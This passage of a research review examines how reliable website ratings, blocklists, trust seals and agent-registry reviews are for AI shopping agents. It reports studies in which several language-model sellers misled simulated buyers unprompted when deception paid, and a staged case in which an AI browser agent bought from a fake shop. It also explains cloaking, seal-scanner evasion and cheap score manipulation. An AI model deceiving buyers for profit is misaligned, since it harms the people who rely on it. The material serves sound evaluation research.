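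The term λ makes the penalty harsher for merchants with high scores. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so each false claim leads to fewer complaints. They set λ to 3.6, which means a merchant with a perfect score loses 4.6 times as much as one with a score of zero for the same excess complaints. The platform can't check the assumption about buyers, because it never learns which of them a merchant misled.

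Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% when the platform forgave no complaints. But the penalty alone hardly changed how much the dishonest merchants fabricated, even though a lower score reduced their sales.

Fabrication fell only when the researchers also gave merchants a note after their scores dropped. The note said that a recent change to the merchant's listing had hurt its reputation and sales, and that the merchant should not bring the change back. Compared with the rate among merchants that faced no penalty, fabrication fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and 62 for Llama-3.3-70B, both open models, and by 17 for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. A neutral note given at the same moments had almost no effect.

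Yang and colleagues interpret this as honesty out of self-interest. The note never mentions honesty, but it does give the merchant instructions, so obedience may explain part of the change. A bigger problem is that the shop's owner would have to install the note, and a fraudster wouldn't. Against a fraudster, the penalty can only reduce the number of buyers who reach the shop.

The method fails when complaints about fraud become too rare to distinguish from mistaken ones. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the platform penalizes a shop only if more than 7.5% of all its buyers complain. If 30% of misled buyers complain, a shop can mislead a tenth of its buyers without penalty. If 10% complain, it can mislead half, and if only 7.5% do, it can mislead all of them.

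The penalty would probably work against a shop that never ships its pumps, but perhaps not against one that ships them and later sells its customers' email addresses.

False complaints from competitors could also push an honest shop above the forgiven rate. The penalty would then harm the shops with the best records most. Yang and colleagues tested merchants that tried to stay just below the forgiven rate, but did not test false complaints from competitors.

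### Which findings repeat

The four markets give a bad record very different consequences, which affects what each can show about ratings.

| Study | Sellers and buyers | Rounds | Repetitions | What a bad record costs a seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karten and colleagues | 12 and 12 | 50 | 3 | Sales, if buyers decide to avoid it |
| Erlei and Meub | 4 and 4 | 16 | 15 | Sales, if buyers it cheated decide to leave |
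| Lei and colleagues | 10 and 10 | 10 | 5 | Nothing |
| Yang and colleagues | 30 sellers, with buyers that follow a fixed rule | 5 or 6 | 30 | Sales, automatically |

Only the first two studies test whether agents make good use of a seller's record, and in both, the buyers often failed to. This is the most relevant result for agents that read website ratings. It suggests that a developer should have the browser block purchases from sites below a fixed score, rather than show the model the score and rely on its judgment.

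Dishonest selling also recurs across studies. GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and the four models that Yang and colleagues tested all misled buyers when it was profitable, without being told to. The used-car market provides no evidence of unprompted deception, because the researchers created the deceptive agent.

The evidence that scores alone fail to keep sellers honest is less consistent. The complaint penalty barely changed what merchants wrote, while the effect of recognition in the repair market depended on the instructions given to the sellers.

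These results are a poor guide to how human fraudsters would respond to a penalty. A model that forfeits an $8 stake loses no real money, and one that resets its identity has no bank account or postal address to change. The GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 sellers were also told how many rounds they would play, which gave them a reason to cheat near the end that real shops usually lack.

The scores in these markets were also more reliable than many on the web, because no seller could post fake reviews. On a real review site, the deceptive seller in the used-car market could have used each of its nine names to post good reviews of the others.

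## Field experiments on auditors and blocklists

Field experiments study raters already at work, rather than simulated markets. Researchers change an incentive or an input and observe how the rater responds. These experiments are rare because researchers need a way to know the right answer and often need the cooperation of whoever runs the system. Two groups of experiments are similar to the case of website ratings. In India, economists changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid. Computer scientists put harmless imitations of phishing sites online (real ones trick visitors into giving away passwords or card details) and timed how long blocklists took to list them.

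### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own audit firm, as a website does with a certifier. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the plant's water and air pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

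Auditors' low prices suggested that some weren't taking the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 to carry out.

Working with the regulator, the economists randomly put about half of the 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat under a new system for 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the economists assigned at random, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements in unannounced back-checks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least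 accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for airborne particles, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. Back-checks at the same plants put 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. If plants had been cutting pollution just enough to comply, to avoid the expense of going further, the back-checks would also have clustered just below the limit.

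Across all pollutants, 85% of audit readings under the old system met the legal limit, compared with 56% of back-checks. The new system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest firms.

These figures also limit how informative a pass could have been. Even if auditors under the old system passed every clean reading, they must also have passed about 65% of the dirty ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5. Under the new system, the same calculation gives at most about 7. Some false reporting continued, with auditors putting 39% of particle readings in the band just under the limit, while 14% of back-checks fell there.

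Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. This estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe those readings. The reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an honest report.

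The economists introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers.

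### Who would assign and pay a website's certifier

Assigning auditors or certifiers at random requires someone with the power to impose the assignment. Gujarat's regulator had some of this power because a plant that skipped its audit risked closure, yet each year roughly three in ten plants in the sample still submitted no report. Trust seals are voluntary, so a shop that was assigned a strict certifier could go without a seal. AI developers could change this by having their agents ignore any seal from a certifier that the shop chose itself. The developers would then act as the regulator and have similar power over honest shops.

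Money raised for the study financed the central fund in Gujarat. A permanent fund for websites could charge each site a flat fee or charge the companies whose agents use the ratings. Either way, certifiers would depend on whoever ran the fund for their next assignment.

A back-check of a website would be a second inspection that neither the site nor its certifier could predict. Gujarat's ordinary audits were by appointment, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. A website does something similar when it cloaks its page, showing a certifier's scanner different content from what customers see. The second inspector would therefore have to look like an ordinary customer. Comparing two scans might be enough to check a malware seal, but the inspector would have to order a pump to find out whether the pump shop delivers.

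Accuracy bonuses depend on reliable back-checks. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the back-checks might begin to collude with the auditors if the scheme ran longer than the two years they studied.

Later evidence from Italy is more specific about random assignment. Mayors chose the auditors of their own towns' budgets until a 2011 reform introduced a random draw. Each town switched when its current auditor's term expired, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, so towns that had switched could be compared with towns that hadn't. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found lasting improvements in budget surpluses and debt repayments, especially where the risk of capture had been highest. The improvements were larger with more expert auditors, so a random draw may work less well if it often picks people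 who don't know the subject. This was a natural experiment, not a randomised trial, and healthier budgets are only indirect evidence of more accurate audits.

There is less evidence on the effect of payment alone. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

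### Timing blocklists with test sites

Researchers can test a blocklist by building the bad sites themselves. In *PhishFarm* (2019), Oest, Safaei and colleagues put 2,380 harmless phishing sites online under PayPal's branding, with permission. They reported the sites to ten anti-phishing organisations and recorded when browsers started to block them. Some sites used cloaking, for example by showing the phishing page only to visitors from certain places or on certain devices.

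Doupé, in *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk by one of the researchers, gives the results for the main round of 1,980 sites in 2018.

| | No cloaking | Cloaking |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that a scanner successfully visited | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| Sites that any browser blocked | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Average time until blocking | 126 minutes | 238 minutes |

Cloaking halved the chance that a site would be blocked and nearly doubled the delay before blocking. But about half of the sites without cloaking also escaped blocking, even though scanners had visited nearly all of them. The experiment also showed that blocking didn't work properly in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Protection on phones improved after the researchers reported this.

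A follow-up called *PhishTime* tested Google Safe Browsing, Microsoft SmartScreen and Opera's blocklist over a year. Browsers blocked basic phishing pages in less than an hour on average, according to APNIC's *Enhancing anti-phishing systems through ecosystem-level monitoring* (2020). Blocking pages with typical evasion techniques took about two hours longer, and 19% of those pages were never detected. Doupé also describes a later test of 150 sites that hid the phishing page until the visitor interacted with the site. Chrome and Opera blocked none of them, and Edge blocked 21.

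These delays are short partly because the researchers reported every site themselves, whereas someone first has to discover a real phishing site. *Sunrise to Sunset* used visits by real victims. Phishing pages often load images or code from the company they imitate, so that company can see when people visit them. *7 Days Later* cites research of this kind as finding that a phishing campaign lasts about 21 hours on average. PhishLabs' *Limited Impact of Blocklists and Browser Warnings* gives the same figure and adds that the average site reached industry blocklists nearly nine hours after the first victim's visit.

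### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Those experiments are now several years old, and both phishing and blocklists have changed. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) is much more recent and covers many kinds of scam. It describes a program that clicks through a website, fills in forms with invented details and checks the site's claims against outside sources. In October 2026, the researchers ran the program on 552,809 websites that they found through a public log of new web certificates. It flagged 4,054 of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 were scams, all of which had therefore obtained a certificate.

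The researchers immediately checked each site against four services, reported it to all of them, and kept checking for seven days. The last column gives the median wait for the shopping scams each service added during that time.

| Service | All scams: at first | All scams: within 7 days | Shopping scams: at first | Shopping scams: within 7 days | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16% | 33% | 13% | 27% | 96 hours |
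| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15% | 31% | 11% | 25% | 109 hours |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16% | 38% | 12% | 33% | 71 hours |
| Norton Safe Web | 20% | 46% | 15% | 40% | 81 hours |

Together, the four services initially caught 27.5% of the scams. They caught 61% of the sites that tried to steal login details, but 17% of the others. A fraudulent pump shop falls in the second group because it is set up to collect payments, not login details.

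The initial figures come from a hard test, because the program found most of the sites when they were new. The seven-day figures may be better than usual, because the researchers had reported every site, and the services confirmed that these reports helped them identify 412 of the scams. Wu and colleagues cite a similar result for phishing alone, in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one site in five, with an average delay of 4.5 days.

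Combining many blocklists helps but still misses some phishing sites. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that found 77,391 new web addresses belonging to phishing campaigns. At least one of about 90 security engines later flagged 80.5% of these addresses, but none flagged the rest. An agent that avoided every site flagged by at least one engine would also avoid any safe site that one of them flagged by mistake.

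The choice of blocklist also matters. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) looked at phishing domains that the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, had already listed. Phishing.Database added them a median of 64 days after APWG did, and Phishunt.io added them a median of 931 days after.

Cloaking is now common in phishing kits, ready-made packages that criminals use to set up sites. *PhishParrot* (2025) cites a study that found it in 2,831 of 2,933 kits. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) found 600 kits that blocked certain network addresses, often including those of research institutions that scan the web. It also found 284 kits with no evasion.

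### Protection in AI browsers

A blocklist helps an agent only if its browser uses the list properly. In a test of 100 phishing sites, LayerX, a company that sells browser security, found that Edge had the best built-in protection, with 54% accuracy. NHIMG's *AI browsers expose a new phishing control gap for enterprises* reports that Chrome blocked 47% of the sites in the same test, while two AI browsers, Genspark and Perplexity's Comet, blocked only 7% each. LayerX says that most of the browsers used Google's protection to some degree, so the difference may come from how they used it. In another test, LayerX found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas stopped 5.8% of malicious pages.

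These tests are small, LayerX benefits from bad results, and the browsers may have improved since. Independent figures would be more convincing, but AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test* (2025) didn't include any of these three browsers. It used 250 phishing addresses to test conventional browsers such as Chrome, Edge and Firefox.

*Scamlexity*, by another security company, Guardio, describes what can happen when a blocklist doesn't include a scam site. Guardio set up a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. Safe Browsing didn't block the shop, and Comet bought the watch despite several clues that the site wasn't Walmart's. This is one staged example, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

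### Buying before the blocklist catches up

With these coverage figures, an agent can estimate how much a shop's absence from a blocklist lowers the chance that it is fraudulent. If 50 of every 1,000 new shops are fraudulent, and Safe Browsing initially lists 12.5% of those and no honest shops, an unlisted shop still has a 4.4% chance of being fraudulent, down from 5%. If the agent waits a week and 26.7% of the fraudulent shops are listed by then, the chance falls only to 3.7%, so a rule against buying from shops less than a week old would do little to reduce the risk.

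Checking the page at the moment of purchase would avoid the delay and, if the rater examined the same page the agent sees, much of the cloaking. But the check must also recognise the scam. Kaur and colleagues used Safe Browsing's Enhanced protection, which adds real-time checks, and it initially flagged only 16% of the sites.

Their own program did better on a separate test set, where it missed 31 of 1,551 scams and wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 honest sites. At those rates, it would flag 49 of the 50 fraudulent shops in the example and about 30 of the 950 honest ones. It took a median of 44 seconds per site, which is fast enough for most purchases. A fraudulent shop might still show the program a clean page if it could tell the program from a buyer's agent. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that a browser fingerprint alone is of limited use for telling agents from people or from one another, especially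 when several agents share one.

Developers could also back-check the blocklists their agents use. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes a permanent programme based on PhishFarm, because the organisation's members often see phishing addresses that experts have reported but that never reach browser blocklists. Such a programme could follow the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors knew that one reading in five would get a back-check, but not which one.

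## Measurements of websites that carry trust seals

To test a trust seal, a researcher has to compare sites that have the seal with sites that don't, and needs an independent way to tell which of them deserve trust. This makes a seal harder to test than a blocklist, for which a researcher can put up bad sites and count how many the list catches. Edelman derived the condition that a useful seal must meet and tested two real seals against it.

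Edelman checked which of about half a million of the most visited websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, were on the member lists of two privacy certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically, judged each site. Its programs entered a different email address into every web form they found, then counted the junk mail that reached each address. They also used a separate virtual computer to install the software a site offered and scan it for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

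| | TRUSTe | BBBOnLine privacy seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites that had the seal | 874 of 516,183 (0.169%) | 284 of 516,182 (0.055%) |
| Untrustworthy sites that had it | 50 of 13,198 (0.379%) | 3 of 13,199 (0.023%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| Untrustworthy share of sites with the seal | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Untrustworthy share of sites without it | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In this sample, sites with TRUSTe's seal were less likely to be trustworthy than sites overall. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 17 to 1 if it had the seal, compared with about 39 to 1 for all sites.

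Only three of BBBOnLine's 287 member sites failed SiteAdvisor's tests, a lower rate than among sites without the seal. But if four more had failed, the two rates would have been about equal. In Edelman's regressions, the seal's link with trustworthiness was not statistically significant.

BBBOnLine may have done better because it required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record, while TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants reported about themselves. But the extra checks were slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates at the time of Edelman's study, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. The Bureau also had a reliability seal with about 50,000 members, whom it checked less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the members with the privacy seal.

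TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, which seems to explain part of its poor result, but not all of it. A site that collects email addresses or offers downloads has more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than a page of plain text. Edelman checked whether complexity explained the result with a probit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. TRUSTe's coefficient was −0.36 without controls and about −0.3 after controlling for a site's traffic and type of domain. Among sites with forms or downloads, it was −0.19, which was still statistically significant.

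### What SiteAdvisor measured

SiteAdvisor's tests didn't match TRUSTe's rules, which mainly concerned privacy policies and complaint handling. A site could send hundreds of emails a week to everyone who registered and keep its seal. Edelman responds that people take a seal as a sign of generally good conduct, so it is right to test general conduct. That test is a fair way to judge whether to rely on the seal, but it can't show that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules. It also tells an agent little about ordering the pump, because none of the tests Edelman describes involved placing an order.

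Edelman discloses his seat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, a commercial firm whose ratings were an alternative to seals. SiteAdvisor therefore stood to gain if TRUSTe looked bad.

Edelman also used old copies of TRUSTe's member list to test the theory that a certifier starts with reputable members and later sells its seal to worse ones. The share of untrustworthy sites was zero among 28 members in January 1998, 1.8% among 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% among 1,554 in January 2006. (These lists include less popular members, so the last figure differs from the 5.4% above.) The 1998 figure means little, since a group of 28 would often contain no untrustworthy sites even at the 2006 rate. The rise after 2000 is better evidence, but Edelman had no tests from those years and judged every site by its later behaviour. A member that was honest in 2000 and went bad afterwards therefore counts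 as untrustworthy throughout.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study in a blog post that September. It wrote that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every site that passed had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool that sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy, and acknowledged that TRUSTe would err towards trusting companies.

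SiteAdvisor's mistakes could explain the gap only if they were more common among TRUSTe's members than among other sites. That is possible, given how complex the members' sites were, though limiting the comparison to sites with forms or downloads should have removed much of the problem. The 12% refusal rate doesn't show that the members were trustworthy either, because a certifier can refuse that share of applicants and still admit many bad sites if enough of them apply.

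Edelman and TRUSTe also disagreed about enforcement. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none of which had led TRUSTe to require a member to change anything, and cited a report of only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe answered that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including its public termination of Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued the company. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had cleared Gratis after an investigation in 2004, and the attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users.

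TRUSTe also responded about four companies that Edelman had named as members. Two of them, Direct-Revenue and MaxMoolah, were no longer in the programme, and in a comment under the post TRUSTe credited Edelman's criticism for such departures. A third, Webhancer, was still certified and would have to submit its tracking software to a new programme. The fourth, FunWebProducts, had never been certified, and TRUSTe had put it on the customer list by mistake.

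That mistake matters for any agent that looks up sites in a certifier's register. Edelman's count also relied on TRUSTe's lists, so it may include other sites that never had the seal.

### Seals for passing a security scan

Some certifiers scan a site for technical weaknesses instead of examining its privacy policy. Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues studied ten of these certifiers, including Norton and McAfee, in *Clubbing Seals* (2014). The ten charged from $84 to $2,388 a year. The researchers found 8,302 websites that used one of the ten seals, and more than a third of these sites were shops.

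The researchers paired 2,238 of these sites with unsealed sites of the same category and nearly the same popularity, then compared them on nine outward signs of good or bad security practice. Only three differed by more than chance would explain. Sites with seals more often stopped scripts on the page from reading their cookies (42% versus 30%), but they less often protected their forms against requests forged by other sites (6% versus 12%) or stopped other sites from embedding their pages in a frame (3.7% versus 5.1%). The seals were therefore close to worthless as evidence of good security practice. Because these signs are only a rough guide to whether an attacker could get in, the researchers also tried to break in.

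Researchers asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. The researchers had one working day per site and found severe flaws in seven. At three of the four shops among the nine, they could order goods or services at any price they chose. Another certified shop returned a database error when it received the request for permission, because the apostrophe in a word like "don't" had reached the database as part of a command. Nine volunteers are too few to estimate how many certified sites have such flaws, and the researchers didn't attack unsealed sites for comparison. But the flaws were often easy to find, and the certifiers' scanners had missed them.

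Van Goethem and colleagues tested the scanners on an online shop they built with twelve known flaws. Eight of the ten certifiers accepted it as a customer, while the other two insisted on proof of a real business. The best scanner found 5 of the 11 flaws within its scope, and two scanners found none. General-purpose scanning tools did only a little better, finding 5 or 6 of the 11, so part of the problem was the technology. Certifiers also have a commercial reason to tolerate missed flaws, because a false alarm can remove the badge from a paying customer's site, and the customer will complain.

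The researchers defeated every certifier's scanner by cloaking. They added two lines to their server's settings that sent the scanners to a harmless static page. A shop owner could do the same to keep the badge without repairing the site.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, ran a similar test on six services that certify shops under the card companies' security rules. Their mock shop had 29 flaws that a remote scan could detect. The best service found 21 and the worst found 7. The researchers then repaired only what each service required for certification. All six certified the shop with between 7 and 25 of the 29 flaws remaining, including serious ones.

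Two of the six services used the same scanning system, although one charged $2,995 a year and the other $495. An agent that trusted only shops with both certificates would not have gained an independent second check.

Rahaman and colleagues also scanned 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification. The card companies' rules require shops to pass a scan every quarter. If most of these shops had passed, the certificate can have done little to separate safe shops from unsafe ones.

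### Failed seals that turn invisible

A security seal is usually an image that the visitor's browser fetches from the certifier each time the page loads, so the certifier can withdraw it without the shop's help. At seven of the ten certifiers in *Clubbing Seals*, a shop that failed a scan had up to a week or so to fix the problem before the certifier replaced the seal with a transparent or one-pixel-wide image. Norton's seal, the most common of the ten, stayed visible whatever the scan found.

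A person who visits a shop with a failed seal sees an ordinary page with no badge, but the code that requests the badge is still there. Van Goethem and colleagues checked the sites every day for two months. The seal appeared or disappeared at 333 of them and was invisible throughout at another 189. Together, these were roughly one in eight of the sites that used those seven certifiers. Some seals may have been invisible only because the shop had stopped paying. For three certifiers, the researchers could rule this out by comparing the seal image with the certifier's status page, and they identified 104 sites that were probably vulnerable.

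An agent could run the same check before it enters a card number and learn something that human visitors almost never do, but it would have to fetch the picture or the status page. If it read only the page's code, it would find the certifier's name and a link to the certifier's site, and might conclude that the shop had passed.

Attackers can also read the code, and a seal that vanishes tells them that a shop is worth attacking. They can then use the certifier's scanner to help find the flaw. The attacker buys a seal or takes a free trial for their own site, records the requests the scanner sends, and sends the same requests to the shop to see which one exposes the weakness. One scanner made up to 180,000 requests per site, so knowing where to start saves the attacker a lot of work.

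Van Goethem and colleagues saw no technical solution. Hiding the seal on a site with a security flaw exposes the site to attackers, while leaving it up misleads visitors. The owner can prevent both only by fixing the flaw before the deadline. Public registers of refusals would stop sites from shopping around for a lenient certifier, but they would also show attackers which sites were refused for poor security. Registers would be safer for seals about conduct, since a list of shops that deliver late is of little use to a hacker.

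The researchers also found that a phishing site could display a working seal from any of the ten certifiers by using the seal code from a site that had paid for it. A visitor who clicked on the seal would reach the certifier's real website and read that the site was secure. The only clue would be that the page named the other site's domain. An agent should catch this more often than a person would, because people seldom notice the mismatch and a program can reliably compare two domain names.

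### Why sites keep buying seals

Seals can increase sales to people, regardless of what they reveal about a site. *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) analysed 9,098 shopping sessions from a randomised experiment at one online retailer and found that a seal made shoppers more likely to buy. According to the University of South Florida's *ISDS Professor Finds Trust Seals Help Business*, the retailer sold pharmaceuticals, and the seal raised the share of shoppers who completed a purchase by about 84% and revenue by about 113%.

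These figures are probably far above what a typical shop could expect. People may be unusually cautious about buying medicines online, and some buyers may have been responding to the seal company's money-back guarantee as well as its badge. The company, which wanted research it could show to clients, approached the researchers and ran the experiment.

*Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) used similar experiments at 493 retailers, covering more than 250,000 transactions. Seals were most effective for small shops and first-time customers, and displaying more than two could reduce sales. Sizebay, which sells software to online shops, reports that the odds of a completed purchase rose by 14% and revenue by 10%, figures that appear to come from this study.

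Even a 10% increase in orders would make seals especially attractive to fraudsters. Suppose the pump shop takes $10,000 a month in orders and a seal adds $1,000. If the shop is honest and keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, it gains $100 a month, or $1,200 a year, so it might pay $300 for a seal but not $2,388. If it never ships anything, it keeps the whole $1,000 and earns back even the $2,388 fee in less than three months.

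Nobody knows whether real seals increase sales to AI agents in the same way, and even people don't always respond well to them. In an online experiment with 757 participants, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (*Why So Skeptical?*, 2024) found that people who doubted a seal felt less protected and trusted the company behind the website less.

### A seal that recorded keystrokes

Adding a seal can also make a site more dangerous. Some certifiers supply their badge as a script, a program that runs inside the shop's page and may be able to read what visitors type. In 2019, hackers added two keyloggers, programs that record keystrokes, to the script for the trust seal of Best of the Web, a website directory. Willem de Groot, the researcher who discovered the keyloggers, dated the first to 24 April and the second to early May, according to IT Security Guru's *Web Trust Seal supply chain attack* (2019).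 Infosecurity Magazine's *Supply Chain Attack Hits Best of the Web Website* reports that more than 100 websites were still linked to the seal when de Groot reported the attack on 13 May. Best of the Web confirmed the breach and promised a full security audit.

Hackers who breached one certifier exposed all the shops at once, although the shops' only mistake was displaying its badge. This is another drawback of relying on a shared rater.

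The same thing can happen with review scores. On 14 May 2026, the security company Zscaler found malicious code in the Okendo Reviews widget, which displays customer reviews on shops' pages. More than 18,000 brands use Okendo, according to Zscaler's *SmartApeSG Launches Okendo Reviews Supply Chain Attack* (2026). An agent that queries the certifier or review platform directly doesn't need this code, but it can still run into a hacked script that the shop put on its page for human visitors.

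### How old the evidence is

Edelman's data on TRUSTe and BBBOnLine are about 20 years old, and Van Goethem and colleagues published their study, *Clubbing Seals*, in 2014. The products have changed since. Even during the 2014 study, McAfee split its seal so that the badge covered only malware, and GoDaddy replaced its own with one called SiteLock. Agents should not apply the 0.45 ratio to current seals.

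Since 2020, few researchers seem to have measured the conduct of sites with seals. Lins and colleagues studied how people perceive seals, and *LOKI* (2025) looked up scam sites' review scores but not their seals. Companies still sell seals. TrustedSite (2026) advertises more than 400,000 certified websites and cites a survey in which 74% of consumers said its badge made them more likely to complete a purchase.

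A new measurement would take fairly little work. A researcher could look up known scam sites and a sample of honest shops in each certifier's register, then calculate the ratio between the shares of each group that are listed. The main difficulty is that any one seal is rare. TRUSTe's seal was on 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites in Edelman's sample. At that rate, it would appear on only about 15 of the 4,042 scams that researchers confirmed in October 2026, so a reliable ratio for a less common seal would need a much longer list of scams.

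## Measurements of open ratings and reviews

Open ratings are easier to study than seals because anyone can post them and the records are often public. The closest example designed for software to read is ERC-8004, a standard for recording AI agents and reviews of them on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single operator controls). Its reviews cover agents rather than websites, but they are meant to let one agent check another's reputation before paying it, and an agent would use a website's score in much the same way.

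The system launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every record up to 13 May, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that listed a service, so most registrations were placeholders. The total has grown quickly since then, and Zhang and colleagues put the number of agent identities on blockchains at more than 550,000 by October.

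Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a usable score, and the registry met none of them. The ratings in an average must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the score at will. Each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than it earns.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
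| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of any interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers suspected of being Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal of suspected Sybil reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent past a score of 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

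Ratings are on different scales because the standard defines a rating as a number with an optional label, and developers choose the labels. Some reviewers gave marks out of 5 and others out of 100. Some used 1 or 0 for yes or no, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. Even ratings with the same label didn't match. Among 19 Ethereum ratings labelled "review", the middle half of the values ran from 4 to 86. Four out of 5 and 86 out of 100 are both good marks, but the raw numbers average 45.

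Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. The agents' scores on one blockchain had no significant correlation with their scores on the other.

### How many false ratings it takes

The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, so one reviewer can set an agent's average to any value. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the average to τ. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

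A draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* had limited ratings to between 0 and 100. That would have stopped this attack but not a slower one. After k false ratings of 100, the average is (nm + 100k) / (n + k). Setting this equal to the target τ and solving for k gives

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with two ratings averaging 85 needs 2 × 5 ÷ 10 = 1 top rating to reach 90. Most agents in the registry had only a few ratings, so the median agent needed just one on each blockchain, and 68% to 88% needed five or fewer.

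Attackers can also lower a competitor's score. The table shows how many false ratings, each between 0 and 100, would move an agent across a threshold of 90 if the program used the average or the median. The counts apply when all the agent's existing ratings are the same.

| Attack | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an agent with 2 ratings of 85 | 1 | 2 |
| Raise an agent with 20 ratings of 85 | 10 | 20 |
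| Raise an agent with 20 ratings of 60 | 60 | 21 |
| Lower an agent with 20 ratings of 95 | 2 | 20 |

Taking the median rating protects best against sabotage. When ratings are averaged and the threshold is high, two zeros are enough to disqualify a well-rated agent, while it takes ten top ratings to lift a slightly worse one past the threshold. But the median makes it easier to promote a poor agent, because an attacker only has to outnumber the honest reviewers. At Base's prices, 21 false ratings cost about 6 cents.

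Agents on Base with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, 259 times the median cost of manipulating a score there. The attack is therefore cheap, but how much an attacker would gain is unclear because Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether higher scores brought in more business.

### Reviewers who may be the same person

Few reviewers seem to have been paying customers. Only 6.2% of those on Base had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents commonly use, though some of the others may have paid in another currency or used a free service. Reviewers can attach a proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check it, so it accepts false ones too. On Base, suspected Sybils wrote 92.6% of the ratings that came with a claimed proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

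Each reviewer posts from a wallet, a blockchain account that needs a small balance to pay fees. To find suspected Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced where each wallet's first funds came from and grouped wallets with the same source.

Shared funding suggests a Sybil attack but does not prove one. A company might fund wallets for its staff or customers, and strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange can appear connected unless the researcher excludes that exchange's wallets. The 86.8% figure for Base is therefore an estimate that depends on the test, which may have removed honest reviewers.

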